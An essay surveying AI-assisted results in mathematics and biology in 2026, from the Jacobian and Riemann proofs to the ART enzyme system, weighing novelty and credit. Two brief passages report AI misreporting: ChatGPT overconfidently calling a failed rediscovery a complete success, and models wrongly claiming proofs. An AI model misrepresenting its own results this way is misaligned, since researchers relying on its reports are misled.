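A polynomial map takes several numbers and computes as many outputs from them, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near any point. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map can also be undone as a whole, so no two inputs share an output.

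In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified it in a proof checker on the day of the announcement. They report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The first of its three outputs is

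(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

and the other two are about as short. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0).

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can be checked with a page of algebra, but finding it by trial and error would be almost hopeless. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explains why by counting. For the Jacobian determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients have to cancel. A general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 in total.

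Tao's post also gives a geometric explanation, which came after the formula. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different factors splits into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, depending on which factor stands alone, so multiplication sends three inputs to the same output. But it can still be undone locally, because the factor that stands alone remains distinct from the other two after a small change.

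A linear and a quadratic expression together have five coefficients, and two conditions reduce the five dimensions to three. The resulting space would normally be curved, which makes it no use for the conjecture, but with one particular choice of condition it matches ordinary three-dimensional space exactly. Tao proves this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

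In hindsight, the counterexample combines familiar algebra with a surprising coincidence. We can't tell from the formula whether Fable had the geometric picture or found the map another way. The map was new, but the idea behind it may have come partly from the people who explained it.

### OpenAI's ten results

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which solves or makes substantial progress on ten more long-standing problems. An internal version of Astra generated the arguments. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

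The ten results cover a wide range of subjects. One proves that there are groups (algebraic systems that describe symmetry) which finite rearrangements cannot approximate, answering a central question in group theory. Another determines, in every dimension, the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. A third shows that even a rough answer to a basic problem about lattices is hard to compute, which matters for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. At least one result was plainly a combination, since it joined steps from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

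In May, the mathematician Timothy Gowers described how he first heard about the unit distance result. Through a misunderstanding, he thought a model had proved the conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Several of the August results are general theorems, so the models' successes were no longer limited to counterexamples. These theorems may still owe more to persistence than to new ideas, because a theorem can also follow from known methods once someone picks the right ones.

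### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for deciding whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the fluid's speed at some point growing without limit. OpenAI announced on 8 September that such a flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the fullest account of how the result came about.

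The version that OpenAI solved includes an external force, such as a propeller pushing on the fluid. Choosing the force makes it easier to steer the fluid towards a breakdown, but the prize problem requires the force to be smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found most of the strategy. They built a flow from infinitely many layers that each behave well alone but break down in combination. By 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. But adding up the layers made the force rough, so the result did not meet the prize's conditions.

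The remaining step was to find a cascade of layers with a smooth force. OpenAI first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations for about 50 hours. It then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or about a century of combined running time, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The agents exchanged almost five million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the cost at several million dollars. People chose which variants of the problem to attack and steered the work between groups of agents.

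This is the clearest case in which the leading idea came from people. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The rest of the credit is harder to divide. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on the same approach with several AI models, and had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of their progress inspired its attempt. Buckmaster's statement appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may also have benefited from work the pair had done using OpenAI's models. If the agents had seen that work, they deserve less credit for the missing step than they seemed to.

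Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

### Two results in computer science

Two results from November are easier to assess than Navier–Stokes, because people have already worked through the ideas. The first is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Some quantum algorithms can look at their input exponentially fewer times than ordinary algorithms must, but the known examples rely on special structure in the input, such as a repeating pattern. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no such exponential advantage for yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

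The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture had resisted serious attempts by people. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson describes persuading Tao to spend an hour or two on it and welcomes a 19-page proof just announced by two mathematicians, but that proof turned out to be flawed. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof on the third day of a run, using a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson reports that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have read and understood it.

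The second result is an algorithm for minimum spanning trees. The task is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible cable between them. Researchers had long wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on 23 November. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three computer scientists verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

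Researchers rarely disclaim the main ideas of a paper in their own field, so the statement is good evidence that the ideas came from the model. It is not evidence about whether those ideas were new in kind. But specialists can compare each step of a readable proof with earlier algorithms, which is much harder with a proof that exists mainly as code.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 prime numbers up to 100, and a simple formula estimates how many there are up to any larger number *x*. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than √*x*. In August Claude proved a related result about primes, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself.

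Three months later Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the hypothesis and of a generalisation to a wider family of functions. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no explanatory paper. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked it within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that every file compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checking program accepted them. Other mathematicians separately confirmed the result.

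*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines three stages. The first proves that, over long ranges of *x*, a weighted sum over primes cannot rise much above the size the hypothesis predicts. The second shows that a zero in the wrong place would eventually push the sum above that limit, which rules out such zeros on one side of the critical line. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule them out on the other side.

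Most of the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and joins about √*x* of them in a chain. Alpöge says the whole argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. According to the summary of Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge singles out Claude's proposal that the chain should grow with √*x*.

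That proposal resembles the key step in the unit distance proof, where the model took a construction that people normally use at a fixed size and let the size grow without limit. In both cases the individual tools were known, but the resulting calculation looked too unwieldy for most people to attempt.

In March, Tao said that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need either new mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. The proof appears to make a new connection. It is not yet clear whether it also contains new mathematics, because the material specialists would need to judge this has only begun to appear. Lean code records every deduction, but it does not distinguish the few steps that contain the main idea from the thousands of routine ones.

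On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Anyone judging the ideas from the first version would have spent most of their time on code the proof did not need.

Written accounts are following quickly. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, deduces the hypothesis from 13 simpler statements that it does not itself prove. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's shorter version and gives a full proof in more than 500 pages without referring to the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation that leaves one central estimate unproved. So a complete readable proof now exists, but specialists have had very little time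 to study it.

Liu relies only on results from the existing literature, but this does not by itself make the proof a recombination, since every mathematical paper starts from earlier results and proves the rest. It depends on how much of the rest follows standard patterns. Specialists in several fields will have to judge that, because the proof draws on all of them. Outsiders will also find it hard to check the division of credit, and Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude.

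### Is recombination a lesser achievement?

Sceptics are right that the best-understood results of 2026 used known tools. Bloom, in Alon and colleagues' paper, expects some geometers to be a little disappointed by the unit distance construction because it lacks the kind of powerful new geometric method that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. The Navier–Stokes result followed a strategy that two people had already published. This evidence might suggest that models can persistently apply a wide range of published work but have yet to originate anything.

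The usual reply is that most human mathematics is recombination too, and the history of the tools used on the unit distance problem supports this. Hendrik Lenstra and, separately, Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman applied existing towers of number systems to new problems, Lenstra to build codes and the other two to pack spheres. Mathematicians treated those papers as original work. If applying the towers to codes was original, it is inconsistent to call it mere interpolation when a model applies them to distances.

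Even a combination of known tools can be hard to find. A mathematician who knows 1,000 tools can choose among about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, nearly all of them useless for a given problem. Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by how much help an expert would need. If the shortest useful set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities.

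For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try number systems of growing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints would be fairly short. It would probably be much shorter than the list an expert would need to rediscover Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s solution to a related distance problem, which used several surprising ideas.

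The formula also suggests why more exploration helps only so much. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a system needs only about ten fewer bits of hints than a person if it can explore a thousand times as many ideas. A proof that needed 40 more bits would require about a trillion times as much exploration, unless the system was also better at guessing which ideas were promising. This would explain why models did so well on problems with short but unlikely solutions. It doesn't show that they are limited to such problems, and the Riemann proof may turn out to be a counterexample.

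The comparison with human mathematics is weaker for choosing problems and building theories. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says many algebraic and arithmetic geometers work on long research programmes rather than individual problems, and in May he saw minimal effect from AI there. All the results discussed here answer questions people had already posed, most of them decades ago. A new definition or question that other mathematicians found worth pursuing would be a different kind of contribution. Gowers expects AI to become good at this soon, but the 2026 results are not evidence of it.

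These results rule out the strict claim that a language model can only reproduce or blend its training data. The unit distance proof was out-of-distribution both in how it combined its parts and in its conclusion, which contradicted what nearly every expert had written on the subject. Shankar found that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample to the conjecture, whereas a model that simply followed most published opinion would have tried to prove it.

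### How many attempts failed?

A list of successes can make a system look more reliable than it is. Wood warns that the unit distance result gives no information about the cases where models wrongly claimed a proof, which mathematicians know from experience are common. Litt notes that the best autonomous results had come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some portion.

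Few companies publish both how many problems their systems attempted and how many they solved. One exception is a Google DeepMind team, which reported in May that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that figure is the cost per attempt, and we assume it is $300, each success cost about $12,000. The tokens needed for OpenAI's ten solutions in August would have cost about $2,000, or $200 each. The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI describes its ten solutions as a selection, so $200 is not the cost of an average attempt.

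The same problem affects OpenAI's October release of 706 results. A model that solved 706 of 1,000 problems would have a success rate of 71%, while one that solved 706 of 20,000 would have a rate of 3.5%. Both would be remarkable, but a mathematician with a particular problem to solve should expect much more from the first.

If a company releases only proofs that the proof checker Lean has accepted, readers never see its wrong arguments, and the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. Much AI mathematics is not checked this way. Bloom describes a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers that no human has read, in which AI wrote the proof, checked it and prepared the text.

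There is no good human success rate to compare with either, since mathematicians rarely publish their failures. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, another draft appeared that claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without using AI. Within hours, readers using several AI models reported problems in it.

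## What have language models found in the experimental sciences?

Language models have proposed biological hypotheses and designed proteins that held up in laboratory tests. The best-known cases are an explanation of how certain DNA spreads between bacteria, a possible drug for a common cause of blindness, and an unfamiliar group of genes in viruses. None is yet as important to its field as the strongest results of 2026 are to mathematics. People chose the question each time, and in the bacterial case a laboratory had already found the answer but not published it.

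### How an experiment differs from a proof check

In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution with almost no computation, often as soon as a model produces it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Experiments are too slow for some kinds of search. FunSearch needed about a million samples for its results. If each sample took a two-week experiment, a laboratory that ran 1,000 experiments at a time would need 38 years. A system for the experimental sciences therefore has to pick a few candidates well, while FunSearch could succeed even if nearly all its samples were wrong.

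A partly informative test makes a hypothesis more or less likely but doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. One positive result raises the chance to 31%, and a second, independent one raises it to 64%. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the cells used in the experiment may have been unhealthy. Zitnik and colleagues describe feedback from experiments as sparse, delayed and noisy. They propose that AI should keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to run.

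Someone also has to decide what counts as data. A post by Anthropic on agents in biology lists ways to get this wrong, such as accidentally mixing records from two DNA databases or missing relevant records because laboratories labelled them differently. An agent might also treat a partial genome as complete and report that a virus has lost a gene when nobody had sequenced that stretch of DNA. Its program would still run without an error message.

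Choosing a fair comparison also takes judgment. The AI system KOSMOS proposed that the activity of 12 genes could predict how long prostate cancer patients would stay free of recurrence after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared this set with thousands of random sets of 12 genes. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a random set may also predict this quite well. A prediction that beats chance is therefore weak evidence that these 12 genes are special.

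Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that large numbers of machine-generated hypotheses could hold science back if nobody can check them fast enough.

### Gene transfer between bacteria

José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and stretches of DNA that hijack a phage's reproduction to spread to other bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and, usually, a tail that attaches to a bacterium. As The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains, some of these stretches, called cf-PICIs, carry genes for heads but not tails. But the same cf-PICI turns up in different bacterial species, and for years the team could not explain how. Their experiments then showed that the heads join to tails from different phages.

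Before publishing, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0. According to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025), the system returned several hypotheses two days later, and the top one matched the team's finding. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that a new hypothesis can take decades to validate, but researchers who already have an unpublished answer can check it immediately.

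Whether the answer was really hidden is disputed. Most of it was in the team's own 2023 paper, which they gave the system and which reported that this family of elements spreads by taking phage tails. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how they reach new species. The system still had to drop the same-cell restriction, but it may have done so simply by overlooking it. Penadés has said that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system put the pieces together.

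The co-scientist therefore reached its hypothesis by recombining existing ideas, and the step was short. It still deserves some credit, because the 2023 paper did not include that step. But comparing two days with several years is misleading, since much of the scientists' time went into experiments, and the system did none.

The experiments also singled out the right hypothesis. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) includes the system's review of a different answer to the same question, in which the elements travel partly in small bubbles that bacteria shed from their outer membranes, and the review lists several observations that support this answer. A laboratory that did not know the answer would have had to rely on the system's ranking, and one correct top choice is little evidence of how good the ranking is. A better test would use many unpublished results and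 a model trained before each laboratory's closest earlier paper.

### A drug candidate for blindness

With Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, the hypothesis came before the experiment. FutureHouse announced the system in May 2025, and *Nature* published the study a year later (Ghareeb, *Robin*, 2026). According to Clinical Laboratory International, two agents called Crow and Falcon search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments.

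The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin proposed boosting phagocytosis, the process by which the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensitive cells. After a first round of tests, Robin suggested more drugs. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, these led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and further experiments confirmed that it increased phagocytosis.

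Robin then proposed an experiment to measure how ripasudil changes gene activity. Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026) reprints the study's abstract, which reports that the drug raised the activity of ABCA1, the gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. ABCA1 might be a target for new drugs. Robin's other confirmed candidate was KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and that nobody had given to humans.

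FutureHouse (2025) later reported validation in primary human cells, which are taken directly from human tissue and model the eye more closely than many laboratory cell lines do. These results come from Robin's developers, so replication by another laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably. Even if the results are replicated, better phagocytosis in a dish is only a proxy for slower loss of sight in patients, which would have to be measured in a clinical trial.

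The abstract calls the system "semi-autonomous", and ITIF's *AI drug discovery systems could strengthen biopharmaceutical innovation* (2026) notes that people carried out the laboratory experiments. In Boden's terms, the discovery is combinational. Eye doctors already used ROCK inhibitors, the class of drugs that includes ripasudil, but their effect on phagocytosis was less established, and according to the abstract nobody had suggested ripasudil for this disease. The evidence is better than in the co-scientist case in one important way, because no laboratory had the answer when Robin made its suggestion, so the experiment could have proved it wrong.

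### Repeats beside a viral enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery about reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and are widely used in biotechnology. Anthropic says Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say they wanted agents for the search because an ordinary program sorts sequences by features chosen in advance and misses other kinds of oddities. A human expert can notice these but can't read billions of sequences.

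*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. Agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

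One agent made the find while following a secondary line of investigation. Reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and searched known systems and published papers for anything similar. The team named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long.

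The comparison with CRISPR comes from this layout. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, and it later became the basis of gene editing. A CRISPR array stores guides that direct an enzyme to its target. ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR, but Constantin reports that the few known systems with a similar set of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

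Anthropic's scientists tested the array in the laboratory and found that cells copy it into several separate, short pieces of RNA. Published measurements of one *Staphylococcus* phage show that, a quarter of an hour into an infection, up to 8% of the viral RNA comes from the array. So the array is active, but the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does.

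Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects outside scientists' reactions. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, found the work "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota stressed that it does not demonstrate gene editing or a mechanism. Others objected to how Anthropic presented it. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) quotes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The agents used about 216 million tokens, less than a five-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents wrote on Navier–Stokes, but working out what ART does could take a laboratory years.

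### Who saw the repeats first?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his own unpublished work describes the same patterns. Recul quotes him telling CNN that "it is essentially the same finding". According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), researchers say they had been studying these structures since 2022. Mestre had also used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

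Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" implies. Because his work is unpublished, outsiders can't yet compare the two findings. If they match, ART had already been discovered but not published, and the agents could not have learned this from a literature search.

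Whether Mestre's drafts influenced the model is a separate question. Yoon and colleagues have some evidence that the agent did not just recall the answer. In its transcript, the agent recognises the repeats from the sequence itself, and they trace this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This explains how the agent could see the repeats, but not why it judged them worth reporting. A model that had already encountered the idea in training might make that judgment more readily. Anthropic could answer much of this by searching the training data for the drafts, or by repeating the run with a model whose training cut-off predates them.

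How much the humans contributed is also disputed. Anthropic says its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and calls such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts". Choosing reverse transcriptases was an expert decision, since this family has already produced many useful tools. But the brief, as Constantin describes it, did not mention repeats. This supports the view of Gustavo Sudre of King's College London that an agent used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

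### Protein design

The results with the clearest measurements come from protein design. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a target, as many drugs do. In August 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, some of the best designs bound several times more tightly than any published one.

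The Next Web also gives a typical success rate in the field of 10% to 15%, but this isn't comparable with 14 out of 15, because several designs can be tested for each target. If each design has a 10% chance of working, testing 20 designs gives an 88% chance that at least one will work. How tightly the designs bind and how the models compare directly with people are more informative. Adaptyv Bio, which ran tests in its automated laboratory, judged that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks.

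People set the targets and wrote a long prompt, and the tests still took weeks. But binding strength gives a clear, graded score, so this work is closer to the problems that suit FunSearch than to working out what an unknown gene does. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most recent AI discoveries came in areas where verification is relatively fast. It also describes a chemistry task in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt. The model finished two analyses in about 20 minutes each and put a compound's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Working at this speed could save chemists a lot of time, but the model was repeating a routine analysis and made no discovery.

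### Tests that models failed

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, tested whether ChatGPT could rediscover a Nobel-winning finding in a simulated genetics laboratory by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results. They conclude that it could make incremental discoveries but not fundamental ones. It did not produce truly original hypotheses or detect anomalous results, and it overconfidently described its attempt as a complete success.

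The failure is more striking because textbooks describe Nobel-winning results, so the model had probably read about this one. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that language models that could state Newton's law failed to recognise it in unlabelled numbers. But the study of the Nobel-winning result appeared in March 2025, so it tested a model far weaker than those of late 2026.

ART only partly answers the complaint about anomalies. A newer model did report something odd that nobody had asked it to look for, but the repeats were visible in the sequence, and reporting them did not require the agent to abandon a hypothesis. In Ding and Li's laboratory, the model had to notice that a result contradicted its own hypothesis and then give that hypothesis up. Rerunning that test with current models would show whether they can do this too, preferably with an invented genetic mechanism so that they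 could not recall the answer.

For a benchmark from December 2025, experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects of real interest, divided them into smaller scenarios and wrote questions about each scenario. Models answered the questions and also attempted whole projects, proposing hypotheses, designing simulations or experiments, and interpreting the results. They did worse on the questions than on general science tests, and larger models and longer reasoning brought diminishing returns.

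Success on the questions did not reliably predict success on the projects. Models did well on some projects despite scoring badly on the related questions, and the best model varied from one project to another. Unlike a question, a project lets a model try something, look at the result and change course, or get lucky. An exam score, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of whether a model can do research.

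*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026) reports a similar gap between reasoning about science and predicting its results. One check for contamination counted an answer as leaked only if it contained the exact name of something first released after the cut-off date, so it would have missed leaked results without such a name. But leaks would have made the models look better, so they can't explain poor forecasts. Forecasting matters more in a laboratory than in mathematics because a team that can run only ten experiments needs to know which ten are most likely to work.

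Slashdot's *OpenAI's Science Chief Says LLMs Aren't Ready For Novel Discoveries* (2026) summarises a January interview in which Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, said of game-changing discoveries, "I don't think models are there yet". His statement was out of date in mathematics within months, but ART and ripasudil are not yet game-changing discoveries.

### Does science need a community's language?

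In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins gives a reason to think that better models will not close this gap. He starts with BACON, a 1980s program credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to separate data from noise. Collins thinks every claim of discovery by a computer is open to the same objection, that finding patterns in agreed data is different from agreeing on what the data are.

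Collins concedes that computers can discover things people have missed where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, including things people could never find because they lack the speed or endurance. He puts molecular biology in this category and calls it "hypernormal" science, meaning that researchers agree on the entities and relationships and only lack the resources to explore them all. The results from the co-scientist, Robin and ART are all in molecular biology, so he can accept every one of them.

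In other sciences, researchers still have to decide what to look for and what counts as a result. Collins argues that belonging to a group lets them do this. Nobody spoke English before there were groups of English speakers, and no individual controls how the language develops. People absorb a group's knowledge by immersion. Language models imitate membership very well because they have learned from so much of what groups write. But the essay's introduction argues that scientists facing unforeseen problems must invent new language together, and that without a place in such a community AI "can never make a genuine scientific discovery". That claim is too strong to fit Collins's remarks about clean data.

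He is right that people had already decided what counted as data in the laboratory cases. Biologists had sequenced the DNA and sorted it into proteins and families before any agent read it. The ART agents chose what to notice within those categories and did not have to create new ones.

The label "hypernormal" is more of a problem. CRISPR also came out of molecular biology, and biologists understood the odd repeats only once they had the new idea that bacteria record past infections and use the record to defend themselves. Either molecular biology was not hypernormal then, or hypernormal science can produce new concepts. And if Collins can apply the label after a model succeeds, no success could count against his view. He would need to say in advance which fields are still open.

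His account of language also supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. A new term becomes part of a science only when a community adopts it, but the person or system that proposes it need not belong to that community. Duede and Friedman use Bell Burnell's pulsar to argue that a discoverer does not need special competence. The same case shows that someone can notice the decisive signal and leave others to work out what it means. It is an imperfect counterexample because Bell Burnell belonged to a group of radio astronomers.

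A model's exclusion from the community is not permanent either. Scientists such as Mestre already discuss unpublished work with models every day. A model with fixed weights does not learn from those conversations as a doctoral student would, but developers could train it on a laboratory's meetings, messages and failed experiments if the scientists agreed.

Collins would be wrong if a model took raw instrument readings from a field where specialists still disagree about what to measure, and proposed a new category that predicted later experiments better than the existing ones. Laboratories with no ties to the developer would also have to adopt the category, and a full record of prompts would have to show that no person had supplied it. An easier test would be to train a model only on text from before anyone understood CRISPR, give it the bacterial and viral sequences, and see whether it proposed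 that the arrays record past infections.

Neither test isolates the role of the community. To do so, researchers could give one copy of a model only a field's published papers and another copy both the papers and the laboratory's internal discussions. If only the second copy proposed categories that specialists found useful, Collins would be right that the knowledge is in the community but wrong that a model can't acquire it. If both copies kept failing in several fields, even with good raw data, his argument would be much harder to dismiss.

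## How new and how sound are the research ideas that models propose?

Few hypotheses from language models have been tested in a laboratory, because each test takes weeks or longer. Researchers can evaluate ideas more quickly by asking experts to rate them, or by giving a system only older data and checking whether it anticipates later papers. In one well-known study, experts rated models' ideas as more novel than those of other researchers, but the advantage shrank once people carried the ideas out. The best-known system limited to older data mostly anticipated combinations that researchers were already using.

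### Hypotheses drawn from scientists' own papers

For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and invited their authors to rate hypotheses about their own research questions. A language model extracted each paper's hypotheses and, separately, the puzzle it addressed and the background. The team then gave 26 models only the puzzle and background, and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper had stated. Each participating author received five of the generated hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

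The most striking difference between models and people was in how often they proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. For example, a null hypothesis might predict that a drug most doctors believe slows a disease does nothing. The human authors rarely proposed one, and every model proposed them far less often, including a system that could search the web. Bao and colleagues blame the training data. Journals rarely publish null results, and much of what scientists know about failed approaches stays in notebooks and conversations.

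The comparison somewhat favours the authors, because their hypotheses came from finished papers. They had often seen preliminary results, and some may have settled on "no effect" after finding none. Giving the models more information did not close the gap, but no text input can replace that experience. The low rate also doesn't show that a model would do badly if asked specifically for a null hypothesis.

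The team also measured how similar the hypotheses for each paper were. Models that answer without a long chain of reasoning tended to converge on the same few ideas. Reasoning models produced a wider range, with no significant difference in diversity from the human authors. So training on text does not inevitably lead to repetitive ideas. But the measure compares the overall meaning of two statements and doesn't show whether they differ in mechanism or only in subject.

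Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. Among the other ratings, a hypothesis's probability of being true mattered much more than its novelty or feasibility. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the models' hypotheses, however highly they rated them. If researchers choose from a model's suggestions in this way, they will discard many of the unusual ones, and the published work will be less varied than the model's suggestions.

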